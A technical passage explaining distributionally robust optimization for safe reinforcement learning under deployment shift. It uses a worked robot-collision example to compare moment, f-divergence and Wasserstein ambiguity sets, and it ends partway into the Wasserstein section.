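# Distributionally robust optimization as a hedge against deployment shift in safe reinforcement learning

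## Safe reinforcement learning, deployment shift and worst-case training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Engineers use it for robots, driving systems and power grids, and AI companies use it to fine-tune language models. In safe reinforcement learning, the program must also keep some measured harm, such as damage from collisions, below a fixed limit. Much of the training uses a simulator or logged data, because trial and error on a real machine is slow and can cause the harm the limit is meant to prevent. Conditions in deployment always differ somewhat from those in training, so a program that stayed within the limit in training may exceed it in deployment.

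Distributionally robust optimization is a way to prepare for differences between training and deployment. The designer starts with one description of how the world behaves, chooses a set of descriptions around it, and trains for the worst one in the set. The method comes from operations research, the mathematical study of planning and logistics, and predates most of modern machine learning. This hedge usually reduces performance in ordinary conditions in return for protection in bad ones, and it covers only the descriptions in the chosen set.

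### Policies, rewards and the cost budget

The standard model of the learning problem is the Markov decision process (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025, *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*). At each step, the system is in a state *s*, such as the position and speed of a robot. The program takes an action *a* and receives a reward *r(s, a)*, and the system moves to a next state *s′* with transition probability *P(s′ | s, a)*. The transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The policy, written π, is the rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random.

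A policy's value is the total reward it earns on average, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\, r(s_0, a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1, a_1) + \gamma^2 r(s_2, a_2) + \cdots \big], \qquad s_0 = s$$

Here *s* and *a* with subscript *t* are the state and action at step *t*. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

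Safe reinforcement learning usually starts from the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost function *c(s, a)* and a cost budget *d*. The task is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cumulative cost is at most *d*. *SGPC* (2026) discounts costs in the same way as rewards, while *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds up undiscounted costs over a fixed number of steps. In both cases the budget limits the average cost, so single episodes may exceed it, and the cost of a disaster is weighted by its probability.

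### A running example

Suppose a robot has an action with three possible outcomes, and takes it once per episode.

| Outcome | Cost | Frequency in training |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0.95 |
| Minor contact | 10 | 0.05 |
| Severe collision | 1,000 | never occurred |

The expected cost is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, which is 0.9 below the budget of 1.4, so the action looks acceptable. But a collision has such a high cost that a 0.0009 probability of one would use up that margin.

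Now suppose the training data hold 3,000 episodes without a collision. With a true collision probability of *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)^3000, which falls to 5% at *p* ≈ 0.001. (By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on an event's probability after *n* trials without it is about 3/*n*.) The data therefore don't rule out a collision probability of about 0.001. That would add 1.0 to the expected cost and bring it to 1.5, over the budget, so the 3,000 episodes are not enough to show that the action is safe.

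More episodes would fix this shortfall. If we treat the contact rate as exact, about 3,330 collision-free episodes would lower the upper limit on the collision probability to 0.0009. But the calculation assumes that episodes in deployment come from the same distribution as episodes in training. If the floor is more slippery at the customer's site, or the camera lags, the collision probability there might be 0.002 and the expected cost 2.5, and even three million collision-free training episodes would not rule that out.

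### Deployment shift and the optimizer's curse

Deployment shift is any difference between the distribution a policy was trained on and the one it encounters in use. In robotics, one form of it is usually called the sim-to-real gap. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) motivate the robust approach in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* by warning that a policy trained in an idealized environment may fail catastrophically after even small changes in the task or the dynamics.

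Some of the difference exists before the environment changes. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, observed that practitioners estimated transition probabilities from historical data and then computed the best policy as if the estimates were exact, although the best policy is quite sensitive to errors in them. Optimization makes this worse because a planner that picks the policy with the best estimated result tends to pick one whose estimate is too favourable, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, add that in a sequential problem the skewed belief persists through the whole planning period, so the result falls further short of the estimate than in a one-off decision. In the running example, an action looks safer than it is when its collisions happen not to appear in the data.

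The same mathematics applies to estimation error and to real change in the environment. More data from the training environment reduces estimation error, but to prepare for a change that has not happened yet, the designer needs some knowledge of what could change.

### The ambiguity set and the min-max problem

The starting point is the nominal model: the transition probabilities estimated from data or given by the simulator, written *P*⁰. Around it the designer places an ambiguity set, which contains every model the policy is to be protected against. (Chen and colleagues, like many papers in reinforcement learning, say "uncertainty set".) A common construction takes a measure *D* of the difference between two distributions and a radius σ, and admits every model that stays within the radius at each state and action:

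$$\mathcal{U}_\sigma(P^0) = \{P : D\big(P(\cdot \mid s,a),\, P^0(\cdot \mid s,a)\big) \le \sigma \ \text{ for all } s, a\}$$

*D* can be one of several measures, including f-divergences, which compare probability ratios, and the Wasserstein distance, which is based on how far probability mass has to move.

Robust training then solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}_\sigma(P^0)} V^{\pi, P}$$

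where *V* with the superscripts π and *P* is the value of policy π when the world follows model *P*. In words: for each policy, find the model in the set under which it earns least, then choose the policy for which this least amount is greatest. With losses in place of rewards the order flips, which gives the min-max form in the survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), *Distributionally Robust Optimization*:

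$$\min_{x}\ \max_{\mathbb{P} \in \mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathbb{P}}[\ell(x, Z)]$$

Here *x* is the decision, *Z* the uncertain quantity, ℓ the loss and 𝒫 the ambiguity set. For safety, the budget has to hold across the set as well:

$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{U}_\sigma(P^0)}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{P}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} c(s_t, a_t)\right] \le d$$

A problem with this constraint is a robust constrained Markov decision process.

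Whether the constraint permits an action can depend on how large the designer makes the ambiguity set. In the running example, suppose the set contains every distribution that can be reached from the training frequencies by moving at most 0.0005 of probability between outcomes. The worst such change moves 0.0005 from "safe" to "severe collision", which adds 0.5 to the expected cost. The worst-case expected cost is then 1.0, and the action stays within budget. If the set allows moves of up to 0.001, the worst case rises to 1.5, which exceeds the budget, and the robot has to choose another action.

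Researchers define "distributionally robust" differently. Ou and Bi reserve the term for models in which the transition probabilities are themselves random and their distribution is unknown, and use "robust" when the probabilities are fixed but unknown. Chen and colleagues call the second case distributionally robust too, since transition probabilities already form a distribution over next states. Ou and Bi note that suitable modelling can convert either formulation into the other.

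### Averages, absolute worst cases and domain randomization

Kuhn and colleagues describe distributionally robust optimization as a blend of stochastic programming and robust optimization. Stochastic programming takes a single distribution as known and minimizes the average loss under it. Ordinary reinforcement learning does this with its nominal model, and it accepts the example action at a cost of 0.5. This approach is sensitive to errors in the assumed distribution.

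Robust optimization, which Allen Soyster proposed in 1973, ignores probabilities and guards against every outcome in a given set. The example action fails under that rule because a collision has a cost of 1,000 and the budget is 1.4. It would fail even if collisions were impossible, since a minor contact has a cost of 10. A robot that plans this way may rule out nearly every movement. Kuhn and colleagues observe that treating all outcomes equally can be too conservative for practical use.

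In the distributionally robust version, outcomes keep their probabilities, but those probabilities can vary within an ambiguity set. If the set contains only the nominal model, the problem reduces to stochastic programming, which optimizes the average under that model. If the set contains every distribution over the three outcomes, the worst one puts all its probability on the collision, and the problem reduces to robust optimization, which guards against every outcome.

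Roboticists more often use domain randomization, in which they train one policy across many simulators with randomly drawn physical parameters and optimize the average result. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) lists mass, friction, actuator strength, delays, sensor noise and outside disturbances among the usual parameters. According to the text, the technique can help when the real robot falls within or near the simulated variations, but there is no guarantee for arbitrary conditions. Very wide variation may make the policy conservative even on the nominal robot and reduce its precision, and implausible combinations of parameters can lead it to learn the wrong behavior. The text recommends measuring the important dynamics first and randomizing over the remaining uncertainty.

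*Learning When to Stop* (2026) distinguishes this approach, which trains on a broad distribution of simulators, from robust training, which uses the worst dynamics in a set fixed in advance. The distinction matters a great deal for a safety budget. Suppose that nine of ten simulators give the example action no collisions and the tenth gives a collision probability of 0.005. The average expected cost over the ten is 1.0, well within the budget, but if the real world resembles the tenth simulator, the expected cost is 5.5.

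Domain randomization can also fail for reasons other than averaging. *SPiDR* (2025), a paper on safe transfer from simulation to real robots, constructs a case in which every simulator is arbitrarily close to the real environment, yet domain randomization still returns a policy that exceeds the cost budget. One action earns a higher reward and stays within the budget in simulation, but its cost in the real environment is slightly too high. The result holds however the designer weights the simulators, even if all the weight goes on one. Worst-case training over the same simulators would therefore also allow the action. An ambiguity set helps here only if it extends far enough beyond the simulators to include the real environment.

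*Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) cites an earlier bound on the sim-to-real gap for uniform domain randomization, which grows as *N*³ log *N* in the number of candidate simulators *N*. The paper studies an alternative that fits the sampling distribution to logged data from the real system, so that training concentrates on plausible dynamics. *Learning When to Stop* credits this line of work with a proof of statistical consistency, meaning that the fit approaches the true dynamics as data accumulate. This helps against estimation error but gives no protection if the system changes after the data were logged.

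### Ambiguity aversion

Some human choices resemble planning for the worst distribution. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, many people prefer to bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls over an urn with an unknown mix, even though the unknown urn may offer equal or better odds. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler formalized it with a theory in which a person ranks options by their lowest expected utility over a set of distributions.

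### From the newsvendor to robust Markov decision processes

Kuhn and colleagues trace the method to a 1958 study by Herbert Scarf of the newsvendor problem. A seller has to order stock before demand is known, and loses money on unsold copies and on missed sales. Scarf assumed that the seller knows only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of demand, and found the order that does best under the worst distribution with those two values. For a unit cost *c* and a price *p*, when trading is worthwhile at all, the order is

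$$q = \mu + \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\sqrt{\frac{p-c}{c}} - \sqrt{\frac{c}{p-c}}\right)$$

With mean demand of 100, a standard deviation of 20, a cost of 2 and a price of 10, the seller should order 115 copies.

Scarf's set is a moment set, which contains every distribution whose mean, variance or other moments satisfy given limits. Such sets dominated the early research, and work in the 2000s, up to a 2010 paper by Erick Delage and Yinyu Ye, made them practical for larger problems. But very different distributions can share the same moments, so a moment set always includes some that ample data would rule out. In the 2010s researchers turned to sets built around a reference distribution, usually the observed data. Aharon Ben-Tal and colleagues built such sets with f-divergences in 2013, and from 2018 Peyman Mohajerin Esfahani, Daniel Kuhn and others used the Wasserstein distance to extend the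 approach to continuous quantities. These sets have a radius, which the designer can reduce as data accumulate.

In parallel work on sequential decisions, Jay Satia and Roy Lave studied Markov decision processes with imprecisely known transition probabilities in 1973. They and their successors confined the probabilities to a polytope, a region bounded by linear inequalities. Ou and Bi report that these models took a lot of computation to solve and often produced overly cautious policies, because a polytope can represent statistical uncertainty poorly.

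The modern form of the robust Markov decision process dates from two papers published in 2005, one by Iyengar and one by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, both of which had circulated in earlier versions. Iyengar showed that the step-by-step method for solving ordinary Markov decision processes carries over to the worst case under rectangularity, the assumption that the worst-case model can be chosen independently for each state and action. *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, the conference version of Nilim and El Ghaoui's paper, treats the problem as a game between a controller, who minimizes expected cost, and "nature", an imagined opponent who picks the transition probabilities to maximize it. It limits nature's choices using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, an f-divergence closely tied to statistical likelihood, and shows that solving the robust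 problem takes little more computation than solving the ordinary one. Iyengar reached the same computational results independently and credited Nilim and El Ghaoui with reaching them first.

*Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) includes a path-planning example in which the robust strategy gave a much better worst-case expected travel time, even with only a crude guess at the level of uncertainty. Neither this formulation nor Iyengar's had a separate safety budget. Iyengar maximized a reward, and Nilim and El Ghaoui minimized a single cost, so any harm had to be included in that reward or cost.

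## Deciding what may change between training and deployment

An ambiguity set protects a policy only against changes in the quantities the set describes, so the designer has to pick those quantities before choosing a shape or a radius. Much of the theory puts the set around the transition probabilities. But a deployed robot can also start somewhere new, misread its surroundings, carry out commands badly or late, or work under a cost function that leaves out a real harm. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau et al., 2025) sorts the gap between simulator and reality into observations, actions, transitions and rewards. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu et al., 2026), a software library for comparing robust methods, adds delays and changes in a scene's appearance or layout.

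### Where a shift can enter

Transition dynamics are the broadest source of shift. Suppose pedestrians in the simulator always keep walking, while some in a real corridor stop without warning. The robot's sensors and motors work as expected, but it hits a person who would have kept walking in the simulator.

Engineers often describe such changes with physical parameters, which they can measure. A robot moving at 2 m/s needs about 0.34 m to stop on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.6, and 0.68 m if the coefficient is 0.3. A policy that brakes half a metre from a person would stop in time at the higher friction but hit the person at the lower. Each friction value produces a complete transition model, so a range of values defines a set of models. This set is usually much smaller than one that allows any change of a given size at every state.

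Starting states matter because a policy learns little in training about states it never reaches. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, points out that a policy can be optimal for one distribution of starting states and still act badly in states it never visits from them. For example, if a robot begins every training episode at its charging station and a customer later leaves it at the top of a staircase, its first move may take it over the edge.

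Errors in observations, errors in executed actions, and delays can each cause the same collision. A fogged sensor may measure the distance to a wall as 1 m when it is 0.6 m. A worn brake that delivers 70% of the commanded force lengthens the stopping distance by about 43%. With a 100 ms delay, a robot moving at 2 m/s travels another 20 cm before the brake engages. Chen, Hu and colleagues observe that a late command makes a walking robot fall over, not just move more slowly.

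The reward or cost signal can be wrong even when the physics is right. Da and colleagues trace this to researchers who design the reward around their simulator and miss cases that occur in the real world. For example, if a cost function counts only impacts above a certain force, a robot can slowly pin a person's hand against a shelf without penalty.

### What a set of transition models covers

Some of these faults amount to a change in the transition probabilities. Suppose that when the policy commands action *a*, the motors carry out action *ã* with probability *A(ã | s, a)*. The next states are then the same as with perfect motors in a world with the probabilities

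$$\tilde P(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{\tilde a} A(\tilde a \mid s,a)\, P(s' \mid s,\tilde a)$$

An ambiguity set that contains this model covers the motor fault, as long as the cost depends on what happens to the robot and not on the command. With a delay, the next state depends on an earlier command, so the designer has to add recent commands to the state before the same rewriting is possible.

Sensor faults change the policy's input but not the true state or the transition probabilities, as Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) stress in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*. They found that policies that are optimal and safe with clean observations can exceed their cost limit when the observations are slightly wrong. One reason is that when unsafe behaviour earns more reward, the optimal policy tends to use its whole cost budget, leaving no margin.

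A transition set is a poor substitute for modelling observation errors such as the fogged sensor's. Near a wall, the policy's correct action is to brake, and the robust calculation checks what could happen after braking. But the false reading makes the robot drive on. To cover this failure, the transition set would have to include a model in which braking near a wall almost always ends in a crash, and a set that large would rule out most useful behaviour. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024) also treats corrupted observations as a separate problem, in which the policy has only partial information about the state.

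An uncertainty set over transitions also doesn't cover errors in the cost function. Suppose that half of the minor contacts in the running example are with people and should have had a cost of 50 instead of 10. The correct expected cost is 0.025 × 10 + 0.025 × 50 = 1.5, which is over the budget of 1.4 even if deployment matches the training distribution. A large enough transition set might still rule out the action, but only by luck. In a drawer-opening test by Chen, Hu and colleagues, a policy was trained across varied physical parameters but without a cost constraint. It opened the drawer reliably but exceeded the budget for strain on the robot's joints in every episode.

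The starting-state distribution also needs its own uncertainty set, because expected cumulative cost is an average over starting states, and the transition probabilities don't determine where an episode begins.

### Fixed shifts and changing shifts

The designer also has to decide how often each quantity can change. For every disturbance, Chen, Hu and colleagues record whether the simulator redraws the value at each step, holds it for an episode or keeps it fixed. Friction at a customer's site is close to fixed, apart from spills and wear. For a delivery drone on short flights, the weather is roughly constant within an episode but changes between episodes. An opponent, such as a driver competing for the same gap, can change behaviour at any step.

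Zouitine and colleagues call the model static if one transition function holds throughout and dynamic if the function may change at every step. They argue that practical problems usually need the static version. An aircraft controller, for example, has to handle a range of masses and shapes, but the aircraft's shape doesn't change from one moment to the next. Most robust algorithms still build on the dynamic version, which is easier to solve.

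An example from Grand-Clément shows why it matters whether the uncertain part of the environment is fixed or can change over time. A policy repeatedly chooses between two actions, one of which leads to a reward and the other to nothing, with no initial information about which is which. If the rewarding action stays the same, the first attempt reveals it, and the policy can choose correctly from then on. If it can change each time, past attempts don't help, and the best guarantee is half the reward on average, which the policy gets by choosing at random.

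The other example has two states and gives a reward whenever the system stays where it is. One transition model always sends the system to the left state, and the other always sends it to the right. Under either model alone, the system ends up staying in one state and receiving rewards. If the two models alternate, the system moves at every step and receives no reward. A policy tested against each model separately would look acceptable but could fail completely when conditions switch.

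When the shift can change over time, what the imagined opponent knows also matters. Grand-Clément distinguishes opponents who pick the transition probabilities after seeing the state and the action, after seeing only the state, or before seeing either. The first kind describes a rival who reacts to each move. The second is more accurate when both sides move at once, and randomizing the policy's actions can help protect against it. Weather doesn't respond to a robot, so a model in which gusts arrive exactly when the robot is off balance is too pessimistic.

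Zouitine and colleagues note that for stationary policies, which ignore the past, the static and dynamic problems have the same solution if the uncertainty set is rectangular. A policy that adapts to the friction observed in its first few steps could do better against a fixed shift. But finding the best such policy is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

When the environment redraws conditions each episode, it can be right to average over them. The ten simulators in the domain randomization example might represent ten equally common kinds of day, one of them icy. Their average cost is then the robot's expected cost per episode over a winter, and it stays within the budget. If the floor is permanently slippery, no better days offset the bad ones. Even with changing weather, the designer should allow for a winter with more icy days by putting the ambiguity set around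 their frequency.

### Separate limits for separate factors

When several quantities can shift, the designer can enclose them all in one set or limit each one separately. Suppose 10% of the robot's training episodes took place on wet floors. Engineers believe this share could rise to 20%, and the collision probability on a wet floor could reach 0.004. For simplicity, assume dry floors cause no collisions and the rate of minor contacts is 5% on both wet and dry floors. With both factors at their limits, the collision probability is 0.2 × 0.004 = 0.0008. The expected cost is 1.3, so the action stays within the budget of 1.4.

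A single set around the joint distribution of floor type and outcome has to allow moves of 0.1 of probability to contain the engineers' worst case, in which a tenth of all episodes shift from dry to wet. That set also contains a distribution in which the whole 0.1 moves from "safe" to "severe collision", giving an expected cost of 100.5. The robot has to give up the action because of this distribution, even though nobody believes that one episode in ten will end in a severe collision.

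The same thing happens with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which splits into two parts. For a context *X* (such as the floor type) and an outcome *Y*, with *P* the training distribution and *Q* a shifted one,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q_{X,Y} \,\|\, P_{X,Y}) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q_X \,\|\, P_X) + \mathbb{E}_{Q_X}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q_{Y\mid X} \,\|\, P_{Y\mid X})\big]$$

A joint set limits only the sum, so the worst case can put all of the shift into the contexts or all of it into the outcomes. Mu, Chandak and colleagues (2022), in *Factored DRO*, limit the two parts separately. They work with contextual bandits, which are one-step decision problems: the policy sees a context, picks an action and receives a reward, and the action has no effect on later contexts. Their method solves

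$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{Q_X:\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q_X \| P_X) \le \delta_x} \mathbb{E}_{X \sim Q_X}\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid X)} \Big[ \min_{Q_R:\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q_R \| P_{R \mid X,a}) \le \delta_c} \mathbb{E}_{Q_R}[R] \Big]$$

Here *R* is the reward, and experts supply the radii δₓ for the mix of contexts and δ_c for the rewards in each context. In the paper's main example, a campaign uses data from past elections to choose letters that encourage people to vote. Since those elections, the share of single-person households may have changed, and so may the effect of a letter on each kind of household. Someone who knows the city may have good reason to expect one of these to change much more than the other.

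Mu and colleagues also found that a joint set can fail to make a policy more robust. If the reward is either 0 or 1, the worst joint distribution gives more weight to every failure equally. An action that fails less often in training then also fails less often in the worst case, so the ranking of policies stays the same and the robust method returns the ordinary policy. With a cost budget, a joint set would still make the limit stricter, but if the only cost is whether a collision occurs, it could not show which action is more fragile.

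On real voting data, the factored method did better than the joint one when policies trained on one city were applied to cities with different populations. In simulation, it did slightly worse than ordinary training when the population barely changed. The analysis assumes that the policy class is too simple to represent the best action in every context. Otherwise, a new mix of contexts would not change the best choice in each one. The mix matters for a safety budget whatever the policy class, because the expected cost is an average over contexts. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2023) uses the same division, with one Wasserstein radius for contexts and another for costs.

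The designer does not need to assume the worst case for shifts that can be measured before deployment. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts* that contexts can often be observed in the new environment before the policy acts there, so the designer can correct for a different mix of contexts. The relationship between context and outcome cannot be observed in advance, so their ambiguity set covers only changes in this relationship, which are called concept drift. In the example, a site visit might show that 15% of the floor is wet. Fixing that share lowers the worst-case expected cost from 1.3 to 1.1. The collision probability on wet floors still needs a worst case, since measuring it would require risking collisions.

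In simulations without any change in contexts, Wang and colleagues compared their method with one based on a joint set. At a radius of 0.1 and with 19,500 training examples, their policy's estimated worst-case reward was 0.168, against 0.062 for the joint method. Their method optimizes this measure, which favours it. On test data with random shifts of the same size, the lowest average rewards were much closer, at 0.217 and 0.202. Their method also performed better on data from a French experiment that assigned job seekers to public or private counselling.

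A weakness of separate limits is that they allow every factor to reach its extreme at the same time. If wet floors are common only where the flooring has good grip, the combination of 20% wet floor and a collision probability of 0.004 may never occur. If there is evidence to support it, the designer can add a limit on the combination.

### The written record

Before computing anything, the practitioner should write down what may change, how much and how often, and the evidence for each judgment. Chen, Hu and colleagues provide a useful example for a humanoid robot. They list training ranges for friction (0.2 to 1.1), link mass (0.7 to 1.3 times nominal) and action delay (20 to 60 ms), along with test values outside those ranges, such as a friction of 0.1 and a delay of 80 ms. For another robot, they took the typical delay, 83 ms, from hardware logs. Where no direct measurements exist, Mu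 and colleagues suggest deriving plausible shifts from similar datasets and having a person check whether the worst-case distribution is believable.

A record for the example robot might look like this, with invented entries:

| Variable | Plausible range | How it changes | Evidence | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of episodes on wet floor | 10–20% | By episode | Cleaning schedules at customer sites | Limit on contexts |
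| Collision probability on wet floor | 0–0.004 | Fixed per site | Braking trials with a dummy | Limit on outcomes |
| Brake force | 80–100% of command | Slow wear | Maintenance logs | Range of transition models |
| Starting position | Anywhere on the ground floor | By episode | Customer interviews | Set of starting distributions |
| Camera delay | 0–100 ms | By step | Time stamps in hardware logs | Left out; separate test |
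| Cost of contact with a person | 10–50 | Fixed | Injury data, incomplete | Left out; use 50 |
| Children running | Unknown | By step | None | Left out; no use during school visits |

The entries marked "left out" should each name another safeguard or a restriction on use, because the worst-case calculation gives no protection there.

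## Choosing the shape of the ambiguity set

After listing what may change, the designer decides which distributions count as close to the nominal one. This choice can matter more than the radius. For the robot's example action, common ambiguity sets with radii of 0.05 or less give worst-case expected costs from 0.6 to about 49, against a budget of 1.4.

Every set leads to the same calculation, which finds the highest expected cost over all its members:

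$$\sup_{P \in \mathcal{U}} \ \mathbb{E}_P[c(Z)]$$

Here *Z* is the outcome and *c* its cost. The set usually contains infinitely many distributions, so a computer cannot check each one. Instead, it solves a dual problem by searching over a few multipliers on the constraints that define the set. Any permitted multipliers give an upper bound on the worst-case cost, and under mild conditions the lowest such bound equals that cost. This suits a safety check because a search that stops early can overstate the worst case but never understate it.

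### Moment sets

Kuhn and colleagues write a moment set, the kind Scarf used for the newsvendor, as

$$\mathcal{U} = \{P : \mathbb{E}_P[m(Z)] \in \mathcal{M}\}$$

where *m* lists the quantities to average, such as *Z* and *Z*², and ℳ contains the permitted values. If *Z* is a number and the designer fixes its mean μ and standard deviation σ, the dual problem is

$$\min_{a,b,k}\ a + b\mu + k(\mu^2+\sigma^2) \quad \text{subject to} \quad a + bz + kz^2 \ge c(z)\ \text{ for every possible } z$$

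The constraint describes a parabola that never falls below the cost. The parabola's expected value depends only on μ and σ, so it is the same for every distribution in the set, and the expected cost under any of these distributions cannot exceed it. The best parabola has the lowest expected value.

In the running example, a moment set on the cost itself gives no protection. Fixing the mean cost at its training value of 0.5 fixes the expected cost at 0.5, although the set includes distributions with a collision probability of up to 0.0005. Suppose the designer also fixes the variance at its training value of 4.75. Cantelli's inequality then limits the probability of a cost at least *t* above the mean:

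$$P(c(Z) \ge \mu + t) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + t^2}$$

With *t* = 999.5, the collision probability can be at most about 4.75 in a million. This bound allows for costs other than 0, 10 and 1,000. If those were the only possible costs, fixing the two moments would leave only the nominal distribution in the set. The bound is this low only because the data contain no collisions, which keeps the variance small. A true collision probability of 0.001 would raise the variance from 4.75 to about 1,003.

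Moments are more useful when they describe a physical quantity that causes the harm. Suppose the robot's stopping distance has a mean of 0.34 m and a standard deviation of 0.02 m, and it brakes 0.5 m from a person. By Cantelli's inequality, the probability that it fails to stop in time could be as high as 1.5%, for an expected cost of about 15 if each collision costs 1,000. The moment set also includes the normal distribution with the same moments, under which the probability is less than one in a trillion.

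Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, find it curious to assume that someone knows the moments exactly and nothing else about the distribution. Later moment sets partly address this objection by allowing a range for each moment. Kuhn and colleagues describe Delage and Ye's version, which keeps the mean within an ellipsoid around its estimate and caps the spread. With enough independent data, the designer can size these limits so the set contains the true distribution with any desired confidence. Problems that limit only means and variances are often tractable, but adding limits on higher moments generally makes them NP-hard.

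### f-divergence sets

For a convex function *f* with *f*(1) = 0, the f-divergence of *P* from the nominal model *P*⁰ is

$$D_f(P \,\|\, P^0) = \sum_z P^0(z)\, f\!\left(\frac{P(z)}{P^0(z)}\right)$$

The symbol ρ denotes the radius that limits this sum, since σ already stands for the standard deviation. The Kullback-Leibler divergence uses *f*(*t*) = *t* log *t* − *t* + 1.

The dual for this family uses the conjugate of *f*, defined as *f*\*(*y*) = sup over *t* of *yt* − *f*(*t*). If the set contains only outcomes with positive nominal probability, the worst-case cost equals

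$$\inf_{\eta,\ \lambda > 0}\ \eta + \lambda\rho + \mathbb{E}_{P^0}\!\left[\lambda f^*\!\left(\frac{c(Z)-\eta}{\lambda}\right)\right]$$

For Kullback-Leibler, *f*\*(*y*) = *e*^*y* − 1. Setting the derivative with respect to η to zero gives η = λ log 𝔼[*e*^(*c*/λ)], and substituting this leaves a problem in one variable:

$$\inf_{\lambda > 0}\ \lambda\rho + \lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{P^0}\!\left[e^{c(Z)/\lambda}\right]$$

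In the worst distribution, each outcome's probability is its nominal probability times *e*^(*c*/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. A smaller λ shifts more weight to outcomes with higher *c*.

For the robot and a radius of 0.05, the best λ is about 9.41. This multiplies the weight of a minor contact relative to a safe outcome by *e*^(10/9.41) ≈ 2.89. The contact probability rises from 0.05 to about 0.132 and the expected cost from 0.5 to about 1.32, so the action stays within budget. The expected cost would reach the budget at a radius of about 0.059.

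The collision does not affect this result because its nominal probability is zero, and multiplying zero by any factor leaves it at zero. At a radius of log 20 ≈ 3.0, the worst-case distribution puts all its probability on minor contact, and the expected cost is 10. A larger radius would not increase the expected cost, however high the collision cost.

The Pearson chi-squared divergence, with *f*(*t*) = (*t* − 1)², also has this limitation. It gives a simple upper bound on the expected cost:

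$$\mathbb{E}_P[c(Z)] \le \mathbb{E}_{P^0}[c(Z)] + \sqrt{\rho\, \mathrm{Var}_{P^0}[c(Z)]}$$

In the example, this is 0.5 + √(0.05 × 4.75) ≈ 0.99. The safety margin grows with the variance in the data, so rare disasters that have not yet happened add nothing to it.

### Which divergences can include unseen outcomes

If an outcome has a nominal probability of zero, the ratio in the definition is undefined. By convention, the outcome's contribution to the divergence is then *P*(*z*) times the limit of *f*(*t*)/*t* as *t* goes to infinity. If this limit is infinite, an ambiguity set of any finite radius excludes every distribution that gives the outcome positive probability.

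| Divergence | *f*(*t*) | Price of unseen outcomes | Can include a collision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler | *t* log *t* − *t* + 1 | Infinite | No |
| Pearson chi-squared | (*t* − 1)² | Infinite | No |
| Likelihood, or Burg entropy | −log *t* + *t* − 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Neyman chi-squared | (*t* − 1)² / *t* | 1 | Yes |
| Hellinger | (√*t* − 1)² | 1 | Yes |
| Total variation | Half the absolute value of *t* − 1 | ½ | Yes |

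The likelihood divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence with the two distributions swapped. At the same radius of 0.05, the swap raises the robot's worst-case expected cost from 1.32 to about 49.2, because the collision probability can reach 0.049. Designers using a software library should therefore check which order it uses.

For a finite list of outcomes, the likelihood set contains every distribution under which the observed data would have at least a chosen probability. The same reasoning gave the earlier upper limit on the collision probability after 3,000 collision-free episodes.

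Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The earlier sets that moved at most 0.0005 or 0.001 of probability were total-variation sets. The worst case moves ρ of probability from the lowest-cost outcomes to the highest-cost one, so finding it only requires sorting the outcomes by cost. With a radius of ρ = 0.01 and all three outcomes allowed, the worst-case expected cost is 0.5 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.5.

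Many papers restrict an f-divergence set to outcomes with positive nominal probability, and Kuhn and colleagues report that most work on total variation does so. In the restricted set, the worst outcome is a minor contact, and the worst-case expected cost falls to 0.6. One set can therefore rule the action out while another with the same name and radius easily accepts it. Definitions also differ in scale. Gao and Kleywegt omit the factor of ½, so a radius of 0.01 under their definition lets only 0.005 of the probability move, for an expected cost of 5.5.

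A designer who prefers Kullback-Leibler divergence can add the missing outcome to the nominal model. Suppose the designer gives the collision a nominal probability of 0.0001 and lowers the probability of "safe" by the same amount. The nominal expected cost rises only from 0.5 to 0.6, but the worst-case expected cost at a radius of 0.05 rises from 1.32 to about 13.4. The worst case now depends heavily on the collision probability, which the designer cannot estimate from the 3,000 episodes.

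### Wasserstein sets

A coupling of *P* and *P*⁰ is a plan that specifies how much probability goes from each outcome to each other outcome. The Wasserstein distance is the lowest average distance moved under any such plan:

$$W_1(P, P^0) = \inf_{\text{couplings}} \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{dist}(Z, Z^0)\big]$$

Here *Z* has distribution *P* and *Z*⁰ has distribution *P*⁰. The dual formula for the worst-case expected cost over a ball of radius ρ has one price λ, charged per unit of probability and distance:

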